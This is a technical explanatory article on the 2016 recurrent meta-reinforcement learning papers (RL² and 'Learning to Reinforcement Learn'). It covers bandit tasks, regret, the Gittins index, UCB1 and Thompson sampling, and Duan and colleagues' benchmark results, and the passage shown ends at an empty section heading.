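# The 2016 founding experiments of recurrent meta-reinforcement learning: bandits, small decision processes and mazes

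## Two papers, one idea: training a network so that it learns within a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs that act in an environment, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers normally write the learning algorithm, the procedure that makes these adjustments, by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a machine learns all or part of that algorithm.

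In November 2016 two groups separately presented a simple way to train a recurrent neural network, which has a short-term memory, to learn within a task. The papers were *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley and OpenAI, and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind. Both groups trained a network on a long series of related tasks and then froze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network still got better at a new task as it went along. Since the weights were fixed, the improvement had to come from the memory.

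The aim was to learn new tasks from less data. A well-known system that played Atari video games needed tens of thousands of rounds for each game, which Duan and colleagues put at nearly 40 days of nonstop play, compared with two hours of practice for the human player in the same study. They attributed the gap largely to the lack of a good prior, meaning knowledge that the learner brings to a task before it starts. Training across many related tasks should supply one. However, Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning takes considerably more data up front than ordinary training, and that a learning procedure that fits its training tasks closely may do worse on others.

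### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The simplest tasks in both papers are multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies* (Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, 2012) describes a gambler with a fixed number of coins and a row of machines, or arms, each with its own unknown and unchanging distribution of payouts. In most of the 2016 bandit experiments, an arm pays either 1 or 0, and arms differ only in their probability of paying 1.

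A gambler who does not know the payout probabilities has to split the coins between exploration (pulling an arm to find out what it pays) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). Too much exploration wastes coins on poor arms, while too little risks settling on the wrong one. The balance is especially hard to strike with few coins.

Regret measures how well a strategy manages this. If $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

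$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

If two arms pay off with probability 0.8 and 0.3, a player who pulls the worse one 10 times in 100 has a regret of 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. The formula uses each arm's average payout rather than what it actually paid, so luck in the payouts doesn't change the result.

In most tasks, unlike in bandits, the player's actions change the situation. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and heading, the actions are turns and steps forward, the walls determine the transitions, and the reward is at the goal. Duan and colleagues add a distribution of start states, a horizon, which is the number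 of steps over which reward counts, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. In one fixed Markov decision process, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. When the process is drawn from many and the agent does not know which one it has, the policy also needs a record of the past. For example, two agents at the same junction of a maze should turn different ways if only one of them has already found the goal down the left-hand corridor.

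### Weights and hidden state

A recurrent network keeps such a record in its hidden state, a list of numbers that it passes from one step to the next. With input $x_t$, weights $\theta$ and hidden state $h_t$,

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1}),$$

and the network computes its action probabilities from $h_t$. So two sets of numbers can change. The weights change slowly, when a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts them across many tasks; this is outer training. The hidden state changes at every step, and any improvement that it carries within one task, with the weights fixed, is inner learning. The name RL² refers to this doubling, one reinforcement learning algorithm producing another.

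The two papers use the same words for different things, and it is easy to misread their numbers as a result. For Duan and colleagues a trial is the agent's whole interaction with one task. Wang and colleagues call that an episode, and in their bandit experiments a trial is a single pull. Duan and colleagues' usage applies from here on, to both papers:

- A **task** is one particular problem, such as one bandit with fixed payout rates, and the **task distribution** is the random source of tasks.
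- A **trial** is everything the agent does in one task before its memory is reset.
- An **episode** is one run from a start state to an end, and a trial may contain several.
- A **step** is one action and its result, which in a bandit means one pull.

An episode of 100 trials in Wang and colleagues' paper thus becomes one trial of 100 steps. Duan and colleagues count each pull of a bandit as an episode, so their 500 episodes of bandit play are 500 steps.

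### One trial from start to finish

A trial with two episodes in Duan and colleagues' set-up runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a task from the task distribution, say a maze with a fixed layout and a fixed goal, and resets the hidden state.
2. The environment supplies a start state. No action or reward precedes it, so placeholders fill those inputs.
3. The network updates its hidden state and gives each available action a probability. The program draws one action at random according to these probabilities.
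4. The environment carries out the action and returns the next state, a reward, and a flag that is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. These three items and the action itself form the next input, and the loop goes back to point 3.
5. When the first episode ends, the environment puts the agent at a fresh start state in the same maze. The hidden state stays as it is.
6. When the second episode ends, the trial is over. The program discards the hidden state and draws a new task.

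The network receives the reward as an input because the reward function is part of what the agent does not know. Beck and colleagues note that in ordinary problems with incomplete information, the observation usually leaves out the reward. The network also needs the last action as an input, because the action is drawn at random outside the network and the hidden state alone does not determine which one was picked. The flag distinguishes a jump back to the start from a normal move through the maze.

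Point 5 distinguishes the method from the usual training of recurrent agents, which clears the memory after every episode. Here, whatever the network stored about the first episode is still available in the second. Duan and colleagues tried networks that cleared part of the hidden state at each episode boundary and saw no improvement over the plain version.

After many trials the outer algorithm adjusts the weights, and the cycle starts again. Testing uses the same loop with the weights fixed. Wang and colleagues tested on tasks from the training distribution and from slightly altered versions of it.

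### What outer training maximises

Write $\rho$ for the task distribution, $M$ for a task, $n$ for the number of episodes in a trial and $T$ for the length of each. Outer training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid M,\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]\right].$$

The sum covers the discounted rewards from all $n$ episodes of a trial, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would stop it at the end of one episode. An action in the first episode therefore gets credit for reward in the last. The inner expectation averages over the possible courses of events $\tau$ within a task, and the outer expectation averages over tasks.

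An example shows why this favours exploring early. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm B always gives 1 in half of the tasks and always gives 0 in the other half. In a one-step trial, A is the better choice, because B gives only 0.5 on average. In a ten-step trial without discounting, always choosing A gives a total of 6. An agent that tries B once, stays with it if the reward is 1 and otherwise switches to A, gets 7.7 on average, with 0.5 from the first step and 0.8 from each of the other nine. Compared with always choosing A, trying B lowers the expected reward by 0.1 on the first step and raises it by 0.2 on each later step.

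The outer algorithm can find this strategy without an explicit measure of information. Actions are random during training, so some trials happen to begin with B. Those in which the network then acts on the result earn more on average, so training adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. Neither group rewarded its networks for exploration itself. Wang and colleagues did add a term to the training objective that favours random action choices, but in their bandit experiments they lowered it to zero over the course of training.

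In both papers, the reward from every step counts towards the objective. Beck and colleagues contrast this with set-ups that include some free episodes, whose rewards do not count. Free episodes let an agent take more risks when exploring. Without them, it has to collect reward while it is still learning.

Duan and colleagues remark that maximising this objective amounts to minimising regret, because the best achievable reward in a given task does not depend on the policy, so more reward means less regret. The match is exact only if reward and regret use the same discount factor, but they trained with a factor of 0.99 and reported undiscounted totals for their bandits. Taken literally, the formula counts a reward 100 steps into the trial at 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps in at less than 1 per cent.

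This setup produces learning within a task only if different tasks call for different behaviour. If one fixed routine were best in every task, the network could score just as well by following it without learning which task it was in. The task distribution therefore determines how much there is to learn within a trial.

### The unknown task as a hidden part of the state

An agent in an unfamiliar maze may know exactly where it is but not where the goal is. A standard framework for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the true state. Learning an unknown task can be treated as the same kind of problem, as Beck and colleagues spell out. The full state at step $t$ is the pair $(M, s_t)$, where $M$ is the identity of the task and $s_t$ is the ordinary state within it. The agent observes $s_t$, its last action and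 its last reward, but never $M$, which stays constant for the whole trial.

Duan and colleagues trace the idea back to dual control, a theory that the control theorist Feldbaum published in 1960. Control is dual when the controller's actions affect both the state of the system and the controller's estimate of that state. In the example above, pulling arm B earns a reward and reveals which kind of task this is. Feldbaum observed that dynamic programming, which works out the best action by reasoning backwards from the last step, could solve such problems in principle. In practice, there are usually too many possible states of knowledge for this to be feasible.

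The framework also determines what a good memory has to contain. The Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward for an agent that knows the task distribution but not the task, depends either on the whole history or on a summary that loses nothing relevant. One such summary is the posterior, the probability of each possible task given the history. For a bandit whose arms have independent payout rates, all equally likely beforehand between 0 and 1, the posterior depends only on how many times each arm has paid 1 and how many times it has paid 0. An arm that has paid 1 three times and 0 once has an expected payout rate of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. A hidden state that kept these counts for every arm would hold all the information the Bayes-optimal policy needs.

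Bayesian reinforcement learning computes the posterior explicitly, which is feasible only in simple settings or with strong approximations. The methods in the 2016 papers skip this computation. A general-purpose network receives the history, and outer training determines what its hidden state keeps. The researchers need to be able to sample tasks, but they don't need a formula for the task distribution. However, the network won't necessarily store counts or posteriors, because training favours any use of memory that increases reward on the sampled tasks.

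The agent may also observe only part of a task's state. In Duan and colleagues' maze, it receives an image of the view ahead instead of its position, and the method applies unchanged.

### The two papers side by side

OpenAI's page for the paper by Duan and colleagues is dated 9 November 2016. Wang and colleagues released their paper later that month, citing the earlier one as closely related work that appeared while they were completing their own. Duan (2017) also calls the two studies simultaneous and independent in *Meta Learning for Control*, a doctoral thesis with a revised account of RL². Wang and colleagues published a version of their paper in the 2017 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society.

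| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | GRU, 256 units | LSTM, 48 units; larger for tasks with images |
| Outer algorithm | Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) | Advantage actor-critic |
| Inputs besides the observation | Last action, last reward, end-of-episode flag | Last action, last reward; also the step number, except with images |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8, or tuned for the experiment |
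| Tasks | Bandits with independent arms, random decision processes, mazes | Mostly bandits with related or changing arms, and tasks from psychology and neuroscience |

GRU stands for gated recurrent unit and LSTM for long short-term memory. Both are recurrent networks with gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much old memory the network keeps at each step and how much new input it adds. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long sequences, and gates make this easier.

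The outer algorithms are also similar. Both make an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected, based on a learned estimate. TRPO also limits how much one update can change the action probabilities. The main text of Duan's thesis names a successor, proximal policy optimisation, but its tables of settings still list TRPO. Neither algorithm is specific to bandits or mazes. Wang and colleagues state that they did not aim to compare architectures, and since the two groups ran different experiments, their results cannot show which combination works better.

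Wang and colleagues' bandit networks received the step number as an input, whereas those of Duan and colleagues had to keep track of it in the hidden state. This difference matters because the value of exploring depends on how many pulls remain.

The difference in tasks matters more. Duan and colleagues mainly used distributions with little structure: independent arms, and decision processes with random transitions and rewards. Researchers had already designed strong algorithms for these, some with proofs of good performance, which set a demanding standard for comparison. Wang and colleagues were more interested in distributions with regularities that a general-purpose algorithm ignores, such as two arms whose payout rates always add up to 1, so that each pull is informative about both. A learned procedure can benefit from being biased toward such regularities. The division is not strict,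 since Wang and colleagues also began with independent arms, and Duan and colleagues' mazes have plenty of structure.

### Forerunners

The term meta-reinforcement learning is older than the method. Wang and colleagues credit it to a 1996 technical report by Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, *Simple principles of metalearning*, which did not use neural networks. The same three researchers developed the approach further in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997). Their learner changes its own policy, and the success-story algorithm undoes changes that have not been followed by a higher rate of reward.

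The direct model for the 2016 networks came from supervised learning, in which the learner is given the right answer after each attempt. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a recurrent network on sequences of examples, each sequence from a different function. At every step the network received a new argument $x_j$ and the correct value for the previous one, $y_{j-1}$, and had to predict $y_j$. The correct value came one step late because the network could otherwise have copied it. To predict well, the network had to work out the current function from the examples so far. An LSTM succeeded on simple logical functions where older types of recurrent network failed. The trained LSTM needed about 35 examples to approximate a new quadratic function of two variables with six random coefficients.

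Wang and colleagues used this design but replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward. This makes the problem harder. In supervised learning, the examples don't depend on what the learner does, whereas a reward only gives information about the action the agent took. A network that learns from rewards must therefore also learn which actions to try.

Maes and colleagues had already posed that problem for bandits, with almost the same objective as the one above. They fixed a distribution of bandits and a number of pulls, then searched for the strategy with the lowest average regret on sampled problems. Each candidate strategy used a formula to score every arm and played the arm with the highest score. The score depended on the average and spread of the arm's payouts, the number of times the player had pulled it, and the number of pulls so far. One family of formulas had 16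 or 81 adjustable numbers, and another consisted of short symbolic expressions. On two-armed bandits, the best formulas beat several standard strategies, even after those had been carefully tuned.

In the thesis, Duan acknowledges this line of work but objects that it depends on components chosen by hand. Another limitation is that a formula that scores each arm only on its own record cannot use the results from one arm to judge another. A recurrent network receives the whole history as one sequence, and outer training can teach it to use any regularity in that history that raises the reward.

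## The hand-designed algorithms the networks were measured against

Both groups compared their bandit networks with hand-designed algorithms. Wang and colleagues used UCB, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues used the same three, plus an optimistic form of Thompson sampling, greedy and epsilon-greedy play, and random choice. For bandits with independent arms, both groups drew each arm's payout rate uniformly between 0 and 1. Duan and colleagues gave this distribution to the methods that can use one, and tuned every adjustable constant separately for each combination of number of arms and number of pulls, so these algorithms performed close to their best.

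### Counts and greedy play

Most of these algorithms need only each arm's counts of ones, $s_i$, and zeros, $f_i$. With uniform payout rates, the posterior for arm $i$ is the Beta distribution with parameters $s_i+1$ and $f_i+1$. Its mean is also the probability that the next pull pays 1:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{s_i+1}{s_i+f_i+2}.$$

A pull raises one of the two counts for the chosen arm and leaves the other arms as they were.

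The greedy rule pulls the arm with the highest $\hat p_i$, so it can get stuck on a worse arm. If arm A gives a reward of 1 on the first pull, its estimate rises to 2/3, and the rule stays with A until that estimate drops below 1/2, the estimate for the untried arm B. That may never happen, even if B is much better.

Epsilon-greedy play adds random detours. As Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues (2020) write it in *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent*, the rule pulls arm $i$ out of $K$ with probability

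$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}\{i=\arg\max_j \hat p_j\}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The detours go to hopeless arms as often as to promising ones, and they continue until the last pull.

### UCB1 and Thompson sampling

UCB1 directs its exploration at arms with few pulls. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. At step $t$ the rule pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}},$$

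where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average payout so far and $n_i$ the number of times the player has pulled it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm collects pulls and grows slowly while the arm waits.

The constant $c$ matters a lot in short trials. At step 100, an arm with 10 pulls gets a bonus of 0.96 with $c=1$, which is almost the whole range of possible payout rates, but only 0.19 with $c=0.2$. Duan and colleagues searched for the best value in each setting. They also started each arm with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Without imaginary results like these, UCB begins by pulling every arm once, so with 50 arms and 10 pulls it would run out of pulls before trying them all.

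Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by drawing random guesses. At each step it draws one possible payout rate per arm from the posterior,

$$\theta_i\sim\mathrm{Beta}(s_i+1,\,f_i+1),$$

and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Each arm therefore gets pulled with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. In the optimistic variant, as Duan and colleagues describe it, the algorithm draws $N$ times and takes the draw with the highest probability, presumably meaning the highest payout rate. The highest of several draws tends to come from an arm with a wide posterior, so this variant leans towards arms with few pulls, much as UCB1 does.

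### The exact optimum

None of these rules works out what a pull is worth for later decisions. Dynamic programming does. Let $V_m(s,f)$ be the highest expected reward from $m$ remaining pulls when the counts are $s$ and $f$, and let $e_i$ stand for one extra count on arm $i$. Then $V_0=0$ and

$$V_m(s,f)=\max_i\Big[\hat p_i\big(1+V_{m-1}(s+e_i,f)\big)+(1-\hat p_i)\,V_{m-1}(s,f+e_i)\Big].$$

Working back from $V_0$ gives the Bayes-optimal policy.

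Take two arms with uniform unknown rates and two pulls. The first pull earns 0.5 on average, whichever arm the player picks. If it pays 1, the same arm now has an expected rate of 2/3, and the player should stay. If it pays 0, the expected rate falls to 1/3, and the player should switch to the other arm, which still stands at 1/2. The total is

$$0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23+0.5\times\tfrac12\approx1.083.$$

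Thompson sampling does worse. After a success it stays with the same arm with probability only 2/3, and after a failure it returns to the losing arm with probability 1/3. Its second pull earns 11/18 on average after a success and 4/9 after a failure, for an expected total of 1.028 over both pulls. Random play earns 1.0, as does trying each arm once. Thompson sampling falls short because it still explores on the last pull, when no later pull can use the information.

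Whether dynamic programming is feasible depends on the number of arms and pulls. With two arms and 100 pulls, the player could face about 4.4 million different tables of counts when choosing an arm, a number an ordinary computer can handle easily. With five arms, there are about 43 trillion. According to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), simpler index rules become preferable for two arms at around 1,000 pulls.

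The exact Bayes-optimal strategy can be computed for Wang and colleagues' first experiment, which has two uniform arms and 100 pulls, although they call it intractable in all but a very limited set of bandits. It can also be computed for Duan and colleagues' smallest setting, where five arms and 10 pulls give only 92,378 possible tables of wins and losses. Neither group included it in its comparison.

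### The Gittins index as a price

A second example brings out the value of information. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55, the other has a uniform unknown rate, and there are again two pulls. Always taking the known arm earns 1.10. The unknown arm looks worse, with an expected rate of 0.5, but trying it first earns

$$0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23+0.5\times0.55\approx1.108.$$

The first pull lowers expected reward by 0.05, but in half of all cases it reveals an arm worth 2/3 instead of 0.55 on the second pull. That is an average gain of 0.058, which a greedy player would miss because it considers only the immediate reward.

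If the known arm paid 5/9, or about 0.556, both plans would earn the same. This break-even rate is the index of the unknown arm with two pulls left. For an untried arm the index is 0.5 with one pull left and about 0.591 with three, because information is worth more when there is more time to use it. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, describes the index as the highest price worth paying per pull for the right to play the arm and stop at will. If $X_1,X_2,\dots$ are the arm's successive payouts, and the stopping rule $\tau$ may depend on those seen so far, the index with $r$ pulls left is

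$$G(r)=\max_{1\le\tau\le r}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}.$$

The original Gittins index, from 1979, concerns a game without a last pull and with a discount factor $\alpha$:

$$G_\alpha=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\alpha^{t-1}X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\alpha^{t-1}\right]}.$$

Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal in this discounted game when the arms are independent. Each arm's index depends only on that arm's own counts, so fifty arms require fifty small calculations instead of a single calculation too large to carry out.

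The simplification depends on the discounting. In the discounted game, an arm keeps its index while the player pulls other arms, because the remaining game is always equally long. When the number of pulls is fixed, the arm's index falls during that time, and the order in which the player tries the arms affects what each is worth. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two pulls and two arms whose payouts follow a normal distribution. The first arm has an expected payout of 0, and the player is less certain about it than about the second. The index rule starts with the second arm when that arm's expected payout exceeds 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal policy does so only above 0.116, so the index rule picks the wrong arm between these two values.

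### Guarantees for the long run

The theorems about UCB1 and Thompson sampling concern the growth of regret on any one fixed bandit. For UCB with a large enough constant, Lattimore gives a bound on regret after $n$ pulls of the order

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\left(\frac{\log n}{\Delta_i}+\Delta_i\right),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best arm's average payout and that of arm $i$. A classic result by Lai and Robbins implies that no strategy that does reasonably well on every bandit can have regret that grows more slowly than $\log n$. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior also attains the smallest possible constant in front of the logarithm for arms that pay 0 or 1, but only in the limit of very many pulls.

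Such bounds are nearly uninformative over 100 pulls. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.2, $\log(n)/\Delta$ is 23, but a player who pulled the worse arm every time would lose only 20. Tuning makes the bounds even less relevant, because the value of $c$ that earns the most reward over 10 pulls may be too small for the proof to apply.

Both groups reported averages over many bandits, and a different lower bound applies to average regret. Kaufmann shows that with $K$ uniform arms, the average regret of every strategy eventually grows at least as fast as $\frac{K-1}{K+1}\log^2 T$. For two arms and 10 pulls, this is 1.77. Random play loses only 1.67, because the better of two uniform arms yields 2/3 per pull on average and a random arm yields 1/2. The bound is guaranteed only as the number of pulls grows large, so it cannot serve as a standard for short trials.

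So none of the guarantees, including the one for the discounted Gittins index, ensures optimal play over 10 or 100 pulls, which requires dynamic programming over the counts.

### Two conflicting descriptions of Gittins

The Gittins index is Bayes-optimal for discounted reward over an infinite horizon, as Duan and colleagues write. Wang and colleagues incorrectly call it Bayes-optimal for a finite horizon. Kaufmann states that the discount is necessary and that the policy with the highest undiscounted reward over a fixed number of pulls is not an index policy. Lattimore agrees but notes one exception. When there are two arms and one is known, as in the second example above, the finite-horizon index does give the optimal policy.

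The mistake can be traced to earlier work. Wang and colleagues ran their comparison with their own Matlab scripts and PymaBandits, a toolbox by Olivier Cappé, Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann. In *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms*, the same three researchers had defined the finite-horizon index and written that an existing proof for the discounted game could be adapted to show that the index was optimal. According to Lattimore, they made the same claim without proof in a 2012 paper, which Wang and colleagues cite for the toolbox. Kaufmann had reversed the claim by 2016, but Kveton and colleagues still relied on it in 2020.

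The toolbox very probably computes the finite-horizon Gittins index. In *Project details for pymaBandits*, Cappé, Garivier and Kaufmann (2012) list a Bayes-optimal Gittins strategy for arms with rewards of 0 or 1, available only in Matlab, but mention neither a horizon nor a discount factor. They cite Gittins's 1979 paper, which would suggest the discounted index. However, the toolbox includes code that produced the figures in their own papers, and their experiments in those papers used the finite-horizon index.

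The error makes little practical difference for Wang and colleagues' first experiment. Kaufmann simulated a million games with two uniform arms, for horizons of up to 70 pulls, and found that the finite-horizon index had nearly the same average regret as the exact optimum. Lattimore found almost no difference between the two over 2,000 pulls with two normally distributed arms.

Duan and colleagues took several published approximations to the Gittins index and reported whichever earned most in each setting. The discounting itself may not have reduced earnings much. In simulated clinical trials, *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) reports nearly identical results for the finite-horizon index and a discounted one with a well-chosen discount factor. But Kaufmann and Lattimore made their direct comparisons with the exact optimum on two-armed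 bandits, so these don't establish how close an approximate index comes to the optimum with 50 arms.

### What it means to match or beat Gittins

With two uniform arms, a network that matches the finite-horizon index over 100 pulls earns almost as much as any strategy can. With more arms and an approximate index, a match is weaker evidence of near-optimal play, because the best possible score is unknown and could be noticeably higher. A network may also score above Gittins without contradicting any theorem. It cannot beat the exact optimum on average, though it may by luck on a limited sample of bandits.

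Two algorithms can also earn the same score by different methods. In the first example above, the greedy rule makes the same choices as the optimal policy and earns the same 1.083, but it chooses wrongly in the second example, where the best choice depends on the value of information. A network with the same average reward as Gittins may have learned cruder rules that happen to suit the training distribution.

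Short trials give a trained network an advantage. Outer training rewards it for what it collects within a fixed number of pulls, so it can learn to stop exploring near the end. UCB1, Thompson sampling and the discounted index take no account of how many pulls remain. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance that the game ends after each pull, so even at the last pull the discounted index values information as if 100 more were still to come on average. Duan and colleagues similarly note that most published algorithms aim to minimise long-run regret, which leaves a little room to do better over a fixed number of pulls. The finite-horizon index leaves much less room because it becomes greedier as the end approaches.

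A trained network has more room to beat the Gittins index when the index is computed for a different task distribution from the one being tested. Kveton and colleagues ran 200 pulls on two-armed bandits with a fixed difference between the payout rates, but computed the Gittins index as if the rates were drawn uniformly. Average regret was 9.95 for UCB1, 5.47 for Thompson sampling and 3.89 for Gittins, and a recurrent network trained on these bandits did better than Gittins. When they drew the rates uniformly instead, the network still beat Thompson sampling but lost to Gittins.

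## Duan et al.: bandits with 5 to 50 arms

Duan and colleagues tested nine bandit settings, with 5, 10 or 50 arms and trials of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They drew each arm's payout rate independently from a uniform distribution. For each setting, they trained a network with RL² and averaged its total reward per trial over 1,000 bandits.

Duan's thesis lists the constants chosen for the hand-designed algorithms in each setting. For UCB1, the search covered 11 values of the exploration constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The best value was 0.1 for trials of 10 pulls and 0.2 for all longer trials. For the optimistic form of Thompson sampling, the search allowed up to 20 draws per step. The best number was 20 in three settings, so a wider search might have raised the algorithm's score a little.

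| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
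| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² has a higher average than Gittins in five of the nine settings and than plain Thompson sampling in eight. It matches or beats UCB1 at up to 100 pulls, but at 500 pulls it is behind both UCB1 and Gittins, whatever the number of arms.

The eight wins over Thompson sampling are less impressive than they look. With 50 untried arms, Thompson sampling spreads its first pulls almost evenly. Over 10 pulls it earns 5.2, while random play would average 5.0. The comparisons that matter are with Gittins and the tuned UCB1.

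### Small leads and sampling noise

The leads over Gittins are also small. In the thesis, Duan added exact dynamic programming to the comparison, and it earns 6.7 in 10 pulls with 5, 10 or 50 arms. The 6.8 that RL² earned with 50 arms must therefore be partly due to luck in the sample of bandits. The solver ran out of memory on longer trials after more than eight hours.

The table shows roughly how large such luck can be. A player with 10 pulls can try at most 10 arms, so going from 10 arms to 50 makes no difference to Gittins or greedy play. The 0.1 drop in both averages, from 6.6 to 6.5, is therefore luck. In the 10-pull settings, greedy play comes within 0.2 of the optimum without ever exploring on purpose, so these settings are a weak test of exploration.

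At 100 pulls, RL² leads Gittins by 0.4 with 5 arms and by 0.7 with 10. The best exploration rate for epsilon-greedy play was 0 in both settings, making it identical to greedy play. Yet the published averages for the two differ, with 75.4 against 74.8 for 5 arms and 77.4 against 77.1 for 10. Two evaluations of the same algorithm can therefore differ about as much as RL² and Gittins do. The short and medium trials support the more modest conclusion that outer training on reward alone produced strategies roughly as good as the best hand-designed ones.

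### Fifty arms and 500 pulls

For their learning curves, Duan and colleagues rescaled reward so that random play scores 0 and Gittins scores 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{Gittins}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, this gives RL² a score of (438.9 − 249.6)/(463.7 − 249.6), or 0.88, while UCB1 gets 0.97. In the other two settings with 500 pulls, RL² scores 0.97, and with 100 pulls it scores between 0.99 and 1.02.

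RL² looks worse when measured by regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. The best of 50 uniform arms has an average payout rate of 50/51, so a player who knew it from the start would earn about 490 in 500 pulls. Gittins falls short of that by about 26, UCB1 by 33 and RL² by 51, almost twice as much as Gittins.

With 5 arms, RL² trails Gittins by 4.2. Duan et al. report an uncertainty of ±2.2 for two of UCB1's averages in that setting, so chance could account for much of a difference this size if each method was tested on its own sample of bandits. Chance cannot account for the gap of 24.8 with 50 arms.

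### Finding the best arm

In the thesis, Duan also tested how often each method found the best arm in bandits with 5 arms and 500 pulls. Duan counted a trial as a success if the method's most-pulled arm had the highest payout rate, and sorted the bandits by the gap between the two highest rates. The percentages of successful trials were as follows.

| Gap | Greedy | RL² | Gittins | UCB1, $c=0.2$ | Thompson sampling | UCB1, $c=1.0$ |
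|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 38.3 | 46.1 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 41.3 | 55.1 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 71.2 | 76.3 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 45.7 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 58.4 | 87.1 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 84.6 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

RL² has a lower success rate than Thompson sampling in every row, by 24 percentage points for gaps of 0.05 to 0.1. Gittins also does rather poorly. UCB1 with $c=1.0$ has the highest success rate throughout, but its reward averaged only 369.2, compared with 405.8 for $c=0.2$.

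An agent that finds the best arm can still earn less total reward than one that doesn't. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 0.85 and an agent immediately settles on an arm with a mean of 0.84. It fails the test of finding the best arm but loses only 5 in expected reward over 500 pulls. Another agent pulls the best arm 260 times and each of the other four 60 times. It passes the test, but if those four arms give 0.4 less on average, it loses 96. UCB1 with $c=1.0$ is closer to the second agent because its large exploration bonus makes it keep returning to poor arms.

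Arms with similar average rewards also take many pulls to tell apart. If two arms have average rewards of 0.80 and 0.73, it takes nearly 300 pulls of each before the difference amounts to two standard errors, which is more than the whole trial allows. To maximize reward, an agent should often stop trying to find out which arm is better.

Duan argues that the network's low success rate is expected, because outer training did not reward it for finding the best arm. This explains the gap to UCB1 with $c=1.0$. It does not fully explain the gap to Thompson sampling, which earned practically the same reward as RL² in this setting (402.0 against 401.6) but found the best arm far more often. The two must have lost reward in different ways. Probably Thompson sampling loses a moderate amount in most bandits, because it explores until the end, whereas RL² commits early and loses little in most bandits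 but a lot in some.

The row for gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 fits this reading. About 42 per cent of bandits with five uniform arms fall into that range, and in 12.9 per cent of those RL² pulled a wrong arm more than any other. Staying with such an arm for a whole trial lowers the expected reward by at least 50.

### The imitation test

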